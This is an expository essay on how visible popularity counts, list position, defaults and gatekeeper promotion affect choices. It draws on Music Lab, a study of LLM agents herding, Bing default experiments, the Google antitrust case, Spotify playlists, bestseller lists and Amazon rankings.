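Many rankings also show how many other people chose each option. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested the effect of this information in an online experiment called Music Lab. The experiment offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website popular with teenagers. Visitors chose songs from a menu of bands and titles, rated each one they heard, and could download it for free.

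A random fifth of the visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. The researchers used this group's downloads to measure each song's quality, meaning its appeal to the site's visitors. Everyone else entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

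They ran the experiment twice, with about 7,150 people each time. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. The second time, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs first in the eight worlds.

Visible counts made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has them all. In both experiments, it was higher in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues recalculated the results from the original data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They found a coefficient of about 0.19 without counts, which rose with counts by 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second.

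The counts also made success less predictable. Salganik and colleagues defined

unpredictability of a song = average of |share in world j − share in world k| over all 28 pairs of worlds.

If a song took 6% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, that pair would contribute a difference of 4 percentage points. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the group without counts into random halves and measured how much the halves differed. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and they differed more in the second experiment than in the first. Because the songs were identical and the visitors similar, even a record company that knew everything about both could not have predicted exactly which songs would be most popular in a given world.

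Salganik and colleagues found that quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. According to Hashemi and colleagues, the correlation between a song's share when counts were shown and its share when they were hidden was 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.56 in the second. Squaring these figures suggests that independent appeal accounts for about 55% of the variation in success in the first experiment and 31% in the second. For a song in the middle of the range, one world's chart was weak evidence of how much people would have liked it on their own.

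At least half of the visitors listened to no more than one song. The counts may therefore have worked largely by affecting which songs people heard, much as position did for the hotels.

In the second experiment, the songs with the highest counts also had the top places, so the effects of count and position can't be fully separated. Hashemi and colleagues show that Music Lab visitors strongly favoured the top of the column even when the order was random and the counts were hidden. Position bias therefore probably explains part of the larger effect. The female share of the audience also rose from 36% to 74%, though Salganik and colleagues don't believe this made a substantial difference.

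### False counts and random votes

The counts in Music Lab were real, so a high number partly reflected what earlier listeners had enjoyed, and following it was a reasonable way for a hurried visitor to find a good song. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) removed that reason by displaying the songs' true popularity ranking in reverse, so that the least popular songs looked like hits. In this experiment, which had 12,207 participants, the false popularity became real over time for most songs. However, the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order, and the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

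The original Music Lab worlds show a similar recovery. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt noted that people often copy a seemingly bad choice if enough others have made it, and asked whether such errors last. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the songs' independent appeal. In Hashemi and colleagues' version of this test, the average rank correlation between downloads and appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. A chart of all downloads since launch would hide some of this recovery, because the early downloads stay in the total.

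Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a much smaller intervention in 2013, a random first vote on a comment. Hashemi and colleagues report that one arbitrary positive rating was enough to produce herding. Since the extra votes were random, the comments that got them should have been no better on average than the rest, so later voters had no good reason to favour them. Quality could still explain most of the differences between final scores, but the votes are not independent opinions if each voter can see earlier votes.

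### Language models in the music market

In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues published a version of Music Lab in which language models took the place of people. They tested 13 models, each in 17 worlds. One world had no counts, eight showed counts beside titles in random order, and eight listed the titles with the highest counts first. They ran 168,480 agents, each a single run of a model with an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. An agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and answered yes or no to recommending each one. Every yes raised the count that the next agent saw.

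The study measures how far the counts shifted the recommendations with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i)),

where p(i) is song i's share in a world with counts and q(i) its share in the world without them. D is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. With titles in random order, the models' average D was about nine times the human figure from Music Lab. With popular titles first, it was about four times the human figure. Individual models varied widely. In the popularity-ordered worlds GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, exceeded it more than eightfold.

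Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed the counts less than the other models. D also tended to be lower for models that scored higher on general capability tests. The averages include several small or old models, so they may overstate how much newer models herd.

The next table gives correlations between songs' shares. "Independent appeal" compares the worlds with counts to the world without them, and "first 30" compares the first 30 choosers in a world to everyone who came later.

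| Population | Independent appeal, random order | Independent appeal, popular first | First 30, random order | First 30, popular first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models (average of 5) | 0.738 | 0.689 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
| Other models (average of 8) | 0.487 | 0.336 | 0.866 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |

By this measure, the reasoning models stayed at least as close to their independent choices as people did. Gemma 3 4B was the extreme case. When popular titles came first, its later agents reproduced the first 30 agents' ranking almost perfectly, and that ranking bore little resemblance to what the model recommended when it saw no counts.

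The "first 30" columns probably exaggerate the contrast with people. Thirty Music Lab visitors made only about 35 to 40 downloads in total, spread over 48 songs, while thirty agents could make up to 120 recommendations. The human figures are therefore noisier, which lowers the correlation. The agents' recommendations were also more concentrated on a few songs before any counts appeared, so the first 30 agents may resemble the later ones partly because they all favour the same songs regardless of the counts.

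The test for recovery doesn't have this problem, because it compares each population with itself over time. People's choices moved back towards independent appeal in nearly every world. The models' choices moved both towards and away from it, and the average change was close to zero when popular titles were listed first.

People and models also responded differently to list position. In the worlds without counts, where the order was random, most models picked about equally from all parts of the list. The exceptions were Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, which modestly favoured the top. People favoured it much more strongly, perhaps because few of them would read through 48 titles.

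When popular titles come first, someone who picks the top song may be following the crowd or may just be starting at the top, which complicates the comparison between people and models, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. If people's position bias carries over to these lists, the results overstate how much people follow popularity, and the true gap between people and models is wider than it looks. But if the counts made models pay more attention to the top of the list, position could explain part of the models' herding too. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least popular songs first, which would separate the effect of popularity from the effect of position. Position can't account for the herding in the worlds with randomly ordered titles, where every model still departed from its independent choices.

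Other differences make the human figures only a rough benchmark. People listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could sample as many songs as they liked, while every agent had to pick exactly four. That limit seems to matter. When agents could pick twelve songs from popularity-ordered lists, herding weakened but didn't disappear, with average D falling from 1.19 to 0.75.

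### Short trials and small stakes

Most of these experiments capture a first choice. The Cornell students answered ten questions, and Salganik and colleagues let each person take part only once, so participants had no time to tire of a popular song or discover a better one elsewhere. With a product that people use every day, experience might gradually remove the advantage of a high position, or habit might make it permanent. The recovery in Music Lab came from new visitors making better choices than earlier ones, so it doesn't show that individuals correct their own mistakes. The language-model study doesn't show whether its cascades would have corrected themselves in a longer run.

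The stakes were mostly low as well. A bad search result wastes a few seconds, a bad song does no harm, and the agents had no reward for choosing well. Expedia's customers had more to lose because the listed price averaged $160 a night. Position affected their clicks, which were free, but had no visible effect on how many of those clicks became bookings. People may rely less on position when a mistake is expensive, or these customers may have relied on it less because they had seen photographs and read reviews by the time they booked. None of these experiments raised the stakes while keeping the information the same, so we can't use them to predict how far down a list of surgeons a patient would read.

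## Experiments and court evidence on defaults

Most people search the web every day, often with their browser's default search engine, so a default can shape what they know over years. When Allcott and colleagues made Google users choose between Google and Bing, almost all of them chose Google. The rest of the experiment shows that this is weaker evidence of preference than it looks, because hardly any of these users had been using Bing.

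### Paying people to try Bing

The economists recruited American desktop users in March and April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months and collected earlier ones from the browser's history. The results come from the 1,461 people who searched regularly, had consistently used one search engine beforehand and kept the extension until the end. About 96% of them used Google.

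The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. A control group learned how to change bookmarks, a task unrelated to search. An active-choice group said which search engine it wanted and received step-by-step help with the setting. A third group could earn money, usually $10, by using Bing for at least 90% of its searches for two weeks, and then made the same active choice without payment. The last group could earn $10 by making Bing the default for two days, and received no reminder to switch back afterward.

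| Google users | Bing's share of their searches afterwards |
|---|---|
| Control | 1% |
| Active choice at the start | 2.5% |
| Offer of money for two weeks on Bing, then an active choice | 22% |
| Offer of money for two days on Bing, then no reminder | 40% |

The groups were made up of the same kinds of people, apart from chance differences, and had the same two free products. Someone with only one group's log could have concluded either that almost nobody likes Bing or that two in five people do, depending on the group.

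About two of the 149 people in the active-choice group moved to Bing (1.2%), so the exact figure is uncertain, but the effect of active choice was clearly small. Of those offered $10, 58% switched for the two weeks, and 33% of those who switched then chose to stay. The 33% doesn't apply to Google users in general, because the people who turned the money down probably liked Google more. The 22% in the table avoids this problem because it includes everyone who received an offer, even those who declined it.

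The size of the payment gives some idea of how strong people's preferences were. During the two weeks, Bing's share was 31% among people offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. In the first survey, 61% of Google users had said Google was a lot better. Many of them must have cared rather little in practice if three in ten would switch for $1, while others refused $25, and both kinds of user count equally in a market share.

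### Learning and habit

People who took the $10 offer came to think better of Bing relative to Google. On a scale where 2 meant one search engine was "a lot better", they had initially favored Google by an average of 1.43 points. Two weeks later, the gap had shrunk by 0.53 points.

For some of them, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results, so that the best links on each page came last. These Google users rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before trying it, so they had expected Bing's normal results to be only slightly better than they found the reversed ones. The reversal lowered ratings but had no clear effect on whether people stayed with Bing. It reduced Bing's share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 9 points.

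In an exit survey, a sample of those who stayed with Bing could give several reasons for staying. Two thirds said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. The first answer suggests that they already had a preference for Bing without knowing it, and the second that using Bing created the preference. Allcott and colleagues show that their predictions of market shares hardly depend on which explanation is right. The explanation does matter for interpreting the choice, because years of using Google may have created a preference for Google in the same way, and the experiment included no one who was new to both search engines.

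Active choice removes the default but leaves people's untested beliefs in place. It therefore measures what they want when they choose, which may differ from what they would want after trying both options. The size of the difference depends on how well they know the alternative. Among participants who began as Bing users, 14% switched to Google when they had to choose, and paying them to use Google for two weeks made no detectable difference. Bing users apparently knew Google already. The experiment included only 65 of them, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the contrast with Google users is large.

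### Forgetting to switch back

The two-day default change had the most lasting effect, although it required the least experience with Bing. Of the people offered it, 81% accepted. Among those who made the change, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

In the exit survey, 38% of those still using Bing said they wanted to, while another 42% had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. A comparison between groups gives a similar picture. Bing's share settled at 40% after the default change but at 22% in the group that made an active choice after its trial, a difference of 18 points. If 42% of the 40% stayed because of forgetting or effort, that would account for 17 points. The match is partly luck, because the two groups also spent different amounts of time with Bing, but both methods suggest that a large minority of those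 still using Bing stayed for these reasons.

So even weeks of repeat use can be poor evidence of preference, since many of these people would have used Google if they had remembered to change a setting.

### One preference, different market shares

Allcott and colleagues built a model to separate the causes of Google's lead. In simplified form,

share of the non-default search engine = (1 − φ) × S,

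where φ is the proportion of users who never think about which search engine to use, and S is the proportion who would switch if they did think about it. S depends on what people believe about the alternative and on the cost of switching. The researchers estimate that φ is 34% and that the cost of switching is below one cent per fortnight.

The model implies that about 18% of people using Google's Chrome browser would choose Bing if they knew both search engines well. With Google as the default, Bing's share among these well-informed users would be

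0.66 × 18% = 12%.

If Bing were the default instead, it would also keep everyone who never thinks about it, so its share would be

34% + 0.66 × 18% = 46%.

Preferences are the same in both cases, but neither market share matches them. Goldin and Reck's formula recovers the 18% from the two shares, as it did for the two assistants.

Bing's share among Chrome users is about 1%, well below 12%, because most of them think less of Bing than they would after using it. When the researchers simulate the whole American desktop market with full attention, accurate beliefs and no switching costs, Bing's share rises from 11% to 24%, and Google keeps about three quarters of the market. So most people seem to prefer Google after trying both, though fewer than its current share suggests.

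Comparing browsers directly would overstate the effect of defaults. In the model, Google has 99% of searches on Chrome but only 22% on Edge, Microsoft's browser, where Bing is the default. When everyone on Edge pays attention and chooses freely, Google's share there rises only to 34%. People who want Google tend to install Chrome, and many who stay on Edge have their own reasons for using Bing. Two thirds of Bing users in the experiment mentioned its rewards programme, which gives them points towards Microsoft products. That proportion may be unusually high, since people who answer surveys for money probably like rewards more than most.

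### The cost of a different default

A policy that reduces Google's share could still leave its users worse off. The next table gives the model's predictions for several policies. The last column shows the change in consumer surplus, the value people get from search, expressed in money.

| Policy | Google's share | Change per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 88.9% | none |
| Choice screen on Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
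| Active choice on Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Bing as the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Full attention, accurate beliefs and no switching costs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

Active choice on both browsers slightly increases Google's share, because more Edge users move to Google than Chrome users move to Bing. It also provides 92% of the benefit that people would get from removing every obstacle. Nearly all of this gain goes to Edge users who wanted Google but had not got round to switching. The small change in market share therefore does not show how much users benefit.

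Making Bing the default everywhere would move far more people to Bing, at a loss of $73 a year each. The loss comes mainly from people who strongly prefer Google but never change the setting. The experiment can't measure how strongly they prefer it, because some people refused even the largest offer. Allcott and colleagues therefore assume that nobody values Google over Bing by more than $25 per fortnight. With a cap of $50, the annual loss is about $110.

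The model also assumes that some of these people would put up with Bing for years, even though changing one setting would be worth hundreds of dollars a year to them. The researchers defend this assumption by noting that many people did not return to Google after the two-day switch. But the researchers observed these people for only two months, and some would probably notice eventually. The $73 figure therefore deserves less confidence than the market shares, although its direction is plausible given that most people prefer Google.

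Having people use Bing for two weeks and then showing them a choice screen would lower Google's share by 15 percentage points, with almost no harm to users. This policy would come closest to measuring which search engine people prefer after trying both. Allcott and colleagues concede that it would be hard to put into practice.

### The sample and the researchers' interests

The experiment covers only desktop computers in the United States, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than the average American adult. Adjusting for age, income and education led to similar conclusions, but it can't correct for traits the researchers didn't record. People who sign up for paid surveys may respond more readily to $10 than others would. That would increase the number who tried Bing, but it's less clear why it would affect their choices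 after the payments stopped.

Dropout rates differed somewhat between the groups of Google users. Those who dropped out had rated the two search engines much as those who stayed did, so dropout is less likely to have seriously distorted the results.

The researchers have had ties to both Microsoft and Google. Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and Leon Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's Bing supplied search logs for part of the analysis. Matthew Gentzkow has worked for Google as a litigation consultant and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. According to a ProMarket article about the study, Microsoft had no right to review the paper. The researchers filed a plan for their main analyses before collecting data, which limited their freedom to select convenient results afterwards.

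### Choice screens and other defaults

Regulators have tried active choice on a much larger scale. After a European Union ruling in 2018, Google had to show buyers of new Android phones a screen for choosing a search engine. Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo studied choice screens in Europe, Russia and Turkey. Hovenkamp reports that they found Google's market share fell by between less than 2% and as much as 12%, depending on the country and the screen. In the European Union, it fell by less than two percentage points, according to ProMarket.

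The small effect in Europe is consistent with the American experiment, although the European evidence concerns phones and the American evidence concerns desktop computers. However, a screen that appears only on new phones will change the overall market slowly, so a small early effect doesn't prove that few buyers used it to leave Google.

Familiarity with the alternatives may explain part of the variation between countries. Many Russians already knew Yandex, a large Russian search engine, so they were probably closer to choosing between two products they had tried. The design of the screen also matters. At first, search engines had to bid in an auction for a place on the European screen, so users chose from a list that depended partly on who had paid. Google later made places free.

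The effects of defaults vary even more outside search. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its selection by 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual standards of behavioural research. But several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Effects tended to be larger for consumer products and smaller for environmental choices. They were also larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

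Publication bias can inflate an average like this one if studies that find no default effect are harder to publish and so less likely to be included. Even an accurate average would help little with a particular product, because the effects vary so much. We can't subtract a typical default effect from Google's market share and treat the remainder as the proportion of people who prefer Google.

### The findings in United States v. Google

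In October 2020, the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over the contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarises his findings. The brief gives one side's account, though it quotes his opinions extensively. Allcott and Gentzkow, who worked on the Bing experiment, have filed a brief in the appeal, and their co-author Tobias Salz has joined another.

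About half of American searches went through defaults that Google had secured by contract. Another fifth went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves. Mehta found that people can change the default but rarely do. Many don't know that they have a default search engine, and the effort of finding the setting discourages some of those who do.

In 2021, Google paid $26.3 billion under these contracts, almost four times its other search-related costs combined. Google has a reason to pay even if nearly everyone would pick it anyway, because being the default stops a rival from becoming the default. In the model by Allcott and colleagues, Google's market share falls by about one percentage point if a choice screen replaces its default on Chrome, and by 39 points if Bing becomes the default. The payments are strong evidence that Google expected defaults to affect use, but they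 don't imply that most of its users would prefer another search engine.

Mehta used the figure of one half to measure how much of the market the contracts closed to rivals. That half includes searches by people who would have chosen Google under any default, so it isn't an estimate of how many people wanted something else.

The contracts also affected which alternatives people came across. Apple asked Google in 2009 and 2012 for the option to make other search engines the default without losing its share of Google's advertising revenue. Google refused. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to put Google's search box on the home screen and preinstall Chrome. They could add rival products, but only Samsung did.

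Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, could answer 60% of queries with its own technology. It closed within four years, which Mehta blamed partly on its lack of efficient ways to reach users. The subscription may also have put some people off. So Neeva's failure is weak evidence of how people who tried it compared it with Google.

### Google's quality defence

Google says it succeeded because it built a better product. RTTNews' *Google Appeals U.S. Ruling Finding Illegal Search Monopoly* reports the company's claim that it won through "hard work, bold innovation, and shrewd business decisions". Google also argues that its contracts never stopped phone and browser makers from promoting Bing. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its central legal claim, that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust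 laws".

The Bing experiment partly supports Google, because most people still preferred Google after trying Bing. The Justice Department replies that even the maker of the best product isn't allowed to use contracts to stop rivals from competing effectively. Both could be right on these points. A company can break competition law even if most of its customers prefer its product, so the verdict against Google doesn't show that most of its users would rather use something else.

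The two sides disagree more directly about where Google's quality comes from. Mehta found that search engines need data about what people search for and click on, and that the contracts kept this data from rivals. Google received nine times as many searches as all its rivals combined. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data, which would have taken Microsoft more than 17 years to collect. These findings fit Hovenkamp's model, in which default contracts help make the default search engine better.

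Allcott and colleagues estimate a much smaller benefit from data. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. They predict that if Bing had all of Google's data, the share of searches ending in such a click would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. Their estimate also leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more searches.

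These results conflict less than they seem to. Mehta considered many uses of data over more than a decade, including experiments with new features, while the economists measured the effect on the top link. Still, their estimate makes it harder to attribute most of Google's lead in quality to the extra clicks from its defaults.

### The remedies and the appeals

In September 2025, Mehta let Google keep Chrome but banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors and supply them with search results. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) calls the limits on Google's contracts modest. The ban on exclusive deals also covers Google's AI apps, including its Gemini assistant. AI companies that plan to compete with search engines can also benefit from the orders to share data and supply results.

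Google is still allowed to pay to be the default. Mehta worried that banning the payments would harm the companies that receive them, such as Apple, but he left open the possibility of returning to the question. The Justice Department argues that he should first have asked whether competition could recover without a ban. He had acknowledged that phone and browser makers would have a reason to stay with Google because it could pay them more.

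The experiment gives some reason to doubt that sharing data will change market shares much. In the model, giving Bing all of Google's click and search data leaves Google's share at 88.9%, because most people never find out that Bing has improved. However, the model omits both the supply of search results to rivals and the AI companies that could attract users with a different kind of product.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to overturn the whole ruling, while the Justice Department and the states want a ban on payments for default placement. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) reports the states' warning that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its earlier conduct. *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), a press release from the American Economic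 Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, claims that Google is now using default payments to dominate the AI market too.

The sharing orders have been slow to take effect. At the end of October 2026, Mehta expressed concern about the delay, according to *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026). In November, the technical committee overseeing the orders told him that Google could supply search results to AI companies while preventing them from using the results for "grounding", which means basing a model's answers on them (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

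The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*.

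## Natural experiments on promotion by gatekeepers

Salganik and colleagues could shuffle the songs in Music Lab, but nobody outside Spotify can randomise what it promotes. The company also picks songs that it expects to do well, so they would probably have beaten the others without any help:

gap in success between promoted and other songs = effect of the promotion + gap that would have existed anyway.

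The first term on the right is the gatekeeper's influence over what people choose. The second reflects the gatekeeper's skill at predicting what they would have chosen anyway. To separate the two, researchers look for natural experiments, in which promotion changes for a reason that has little to do with how appealing the option is. Sharp cut-offs in a ranking, sudden additions or removals, and clerical mistakes can all provide such experiments.

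### Songs on Spotify playlists

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, matched Spotify's daily streaming figures for 2017 with the dates songs joined and left its biggest playlists. Spotify's staff choose the songs for most of these playlists. The largest, Today's Top Hits, had 18.5 million followers.

On 5 October 2017, Spotify added "What Ifs" by the country singer Kane Brown to its playlist Today's Top Hits. The number of people following a playlist that contained the song rose from 11.6 to 29.2 million, and its daily streams in the United States rose by roughly 100,000. Four weeks later Spotify dropped the song from the list, and its daily streams fell by about as much. Averaging over many songs, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that a place on Today's Top Hits brought 19.4 million extra streams during a typical stay of 74 days, almost a quarter of the total for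 the average song on the list.

This design assumes that a song's popularity normally changes gradually, so it attributes a jump within three days to the playlist. The main threat is that an editor may add a song in the same week that it takes off elsewhere, and streams were already rising before the additions. Streams fell by nearly as much when songs were removed, which is a partial check, though editors may also drop songs that are fading. The 19.4 million figure also assumes that the effect measured at entry and exit held for the whole time a song was on the playlist.

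Even if the estimate is right, most of those streams may not reflect a decision to hear that particular song, because a follower who presses play gets every song on the list in turn. The estimated gain is about one extra play a day for every 70 followers.

The Global Top 50 playlist offers a cleaner comparison because no editor chooses the songs. It lists the 50 most-streamed songs of a recent day, so the songs in 50th and 51st place are nearly equal in popularity, but only the 50th gets on the list. Around that point, streams normally fall by just under 2% from one rank to the next, but they fall by 6% between 50th and 51st. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that inclusion raises a song's streams by 4.7%, or about 3 million over a typical stay on the list.

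A label that knew its song was in 51st place might campaign to get it onto the list, which would make the two songs less comparable. A larger problem is that the comparison covers only songs near the cut-off. The 3 million figure assumes that a song at the top of the list gains as many streams a day as the one in 50th place, which can't be tested with these data.

Neither method works for New Music Friday, a weekly playlist of 50 new releases that differs from country to country, because the songs have no earlier streams to compare with and editors decide the order. Songs in first place were over 80 percentage points more likely than songs in 50th place to reach the country's daily top 200. When Aguiar and Waldfogel compared the same song across countries where editors had ranked it differently, the gap shrank to just under 50 points. So more than a third of the original gap seems to reflect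 the editors' ability to recognise songs that would do well anyway.

The comparison would mislead if Canadian editors ranked a song higher because Canadians liked it more. The results were similar when the researchers compared only the United States, Canada and Britain, where people listen to much the same artists, and when they left out each country's domestic music. Editors also favour local songs, and large music markets have more of these, which pushes foreign songs down the list regardless of their appeal. When the researchers used this effect to estimate the playlist's influence, the result was similar but much less precise. A hit in one country may also spread to its neighbour, in which case the comparison understates the playlist's influence.

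### The New York Times bestseller list

A bestseller list is meant only to report sales, but readers and shops also respond to it. Sorensen (2006), in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, used mistakes in a newspaper's list as a natural experiment. The newspaper estimates national sales from a survey of bookshops and wholesalers, and sometimes omits a book that sold enough to qualify. Using sales data from shop tills for over 1,200 hardcover novels released in 2001 and 2002, Sorensen found 182 such omissions.

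He compared 44 books that entered the list in the last three places, 13th to 15th, with 75 that the newspaper should have put there but didn't. Novels usually sell fewer copies each week after release. Sales of the listed books fell by 7.6% in a week and those of the omitted books by 22.7%, so being on the list raised sales by about 19%. With so few books, chance could produce a difference this large about 8% of the time.

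The comparison is valid only if the omissions were unrelated to the books' prospects. The two groups had similar prices and genres, which supports this assumption. But the till data missed shops that made up to a fifth of sales, so a few of the apparent mistakes may have been correct omissions of books that sold poorly in those shops.

Sorensen's other method compares each book with its own earlier sales. The printed list reflects sales from three weeks before, so a book's first appearance rarely coincides with the week of high sales that put it there. In his example, a typical novel keeps 70% of its sales from one week to the next. A first appearance on the list raised that share by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 35 points for the eleven debut authors in the sample. It made no visible difference for established authors.

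His draft translates these effects into 13.7% more sales over a year for the average book and 57% more for a debut. The formula appears to divide the extra copies by first-week sales rather than the year's. A year's sales in the example are about 3.3 times the first week's, so the gains over the year would be closer to 4% and 17%.

Shops discount bestsellers and display them prominently for as long as they stay on the list, but the effect appeared almost entirely in the first week. Sorensen concludes that the list works mainly by giving readers new information. Readers expect John Grisham to be on it, but a debut author's appearance can lead them to consider the book for the first time.

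### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells its own products, such as Amazon Basics batteries, alongside those of other companies and ranks both in its search results. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser extension to record what 184 frequent shoppers saw in 3,019 searches. Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 places higher than other products in the same search. After adjustment for price, ratings, delivery and how well the product matched the search, the advantage was 3.8 places. Products with paid promotion had an advantage of 6.6 places.

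Farronato and colleagues adjusted for what they could observe, but they had no natural experiment. Amazon knows how often people click on and buy each product, and the researchers did not. If shoppers like Amazon's batteries more than the price and star rating would suggest, even a neutral ranking would put them higher.

In September 2023, the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which forbids very large platforms to favour their own products over similar ones from rivals. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, tracked the results of 100 common searches on 22 of Amazon's national sites. Until the end of October, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than their visible features would predict. The advantage then fell abruptly to about 20 places, while other major brands kept their positions.

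Shoppers are unlikely to have lost interest in Amazon's products that quickly, so the ranking itself probably changed. The reason for the change is less clear. The drop also occurred outside the EU, so Waldfogel could not use sites there as an unaffected comparison group, and American regulators had sued Amazon in the same month as the EU decision. The data also don't show which ranking was closer to what shoppers wanted. Amazon may have removed an unfair advantage, or it may have ranked its products lower than was fair in order to satisfy regulators.

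### Promotion as information about taste

Gatekeepers can reply that their job is to find what people like, so what they promote is evidence of users' tastes. Spotify tries songs on smaller playlists and moves the successful ones to larger playlists. By the time a song reaches Today's Top Hits, many listeners have already had the chance to skip it.

Amazon can make a similar case. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers in an experiment and used a model to estimate the effects on welfare. Removing the brands lowered consumer surplus by 5.4%. Moving them down the search results brought shoppers no overall gain, because some prefer these products and benefit from finding them near the top. Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, though he and his coauthors state that they had completed the research before then.

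The reply is good but incomplete, because gatekeepers have other reasons to promote things. Amazon has an interest in selling its own products, and in 2018 the three major record labels owned shares in Spotify. In a later study, Aguiar, Waldfogel and a co-author tested for such bias by comparing songs that editors had ranked equally on New Music Friday. If one group of songs does better than another at the same rank, the editors must have underrated it. The researchers found that the 2017 rankings favoured independent labels, contrary to what many in the industry suspected.

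This test holds influence constant, since songs at the same rank get the same promotion. It fails if a high rank helps one group more than the other. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen also found in *Platform Power Struggle* that Spotify promoted new independent songs more than their later success warranted, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels. Spotify may have been favouring suppliers that gave it more bargaining power, or trying out songs whose appeal was harder to predict.

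### When Billboard changed how it counted

All these studies depend on accurate sales or streaming figures. In May 1991, the American music magazine Billboard changed how it counted album sales, which showed how much a ranking can change because of the counting method alone. For decades, shop staff had told the magazine which albums were selling. The Ringer (2021) describes how a shop would give its top 30 and then name other titles that were selling "strong" or "good". Billboard replaced these reports with data from SoundScan, a company that recorded a sale whenever a cashier scanned an album's barcode.

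| Album | Time on sale | Last old chart | First scanned chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garth Brooks, *No Fences* | 9 months | 26 | 4 |
| The Judds, *Love Can Build a Bridge* | 6 months | 98 | 62 |
| Travis Tritt, *Country Club* | 6 months | 152 | 70 |
| Sting, *The Soul Cages* | 4 months | 22 | 56 |
| Fishbone, *The Reality of My Surroundings* | recent release | 49 | 182 |

The figures for Sting come from The Ringer and the others from the Los Angeles Times' *Billboard Redefines What's a Hit Record* (1991). Their figures for Brooks differ, with The Ringer placing him 16th before the change. A country music historian interviewed by The Ringer recalled that the number of country albums on the chart rose from 20 to 34 in that week. Over the following months, rap, heavy metal, alternative rock and R&B also turned out to be more popular than the industry had believed.

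Tastes don't change that much in a week, so most of the jump must have come from the change in measurement. Billboard also kept separate charts for country and other genres, and some clerks entered country albums only on the country sheet, which kept those sales out of the main chart. Billboard staff believed that rap, R&B and classical albums had been undercounted in the same way. Record companies gave shops presents, from television sets to holidays, for exaggerating the sales of new releases. Clerks may also have assumed that a star like Sting was still selling. The old chart therefore reflected the clerks' habits, expectations and incentives as well as actual sales.

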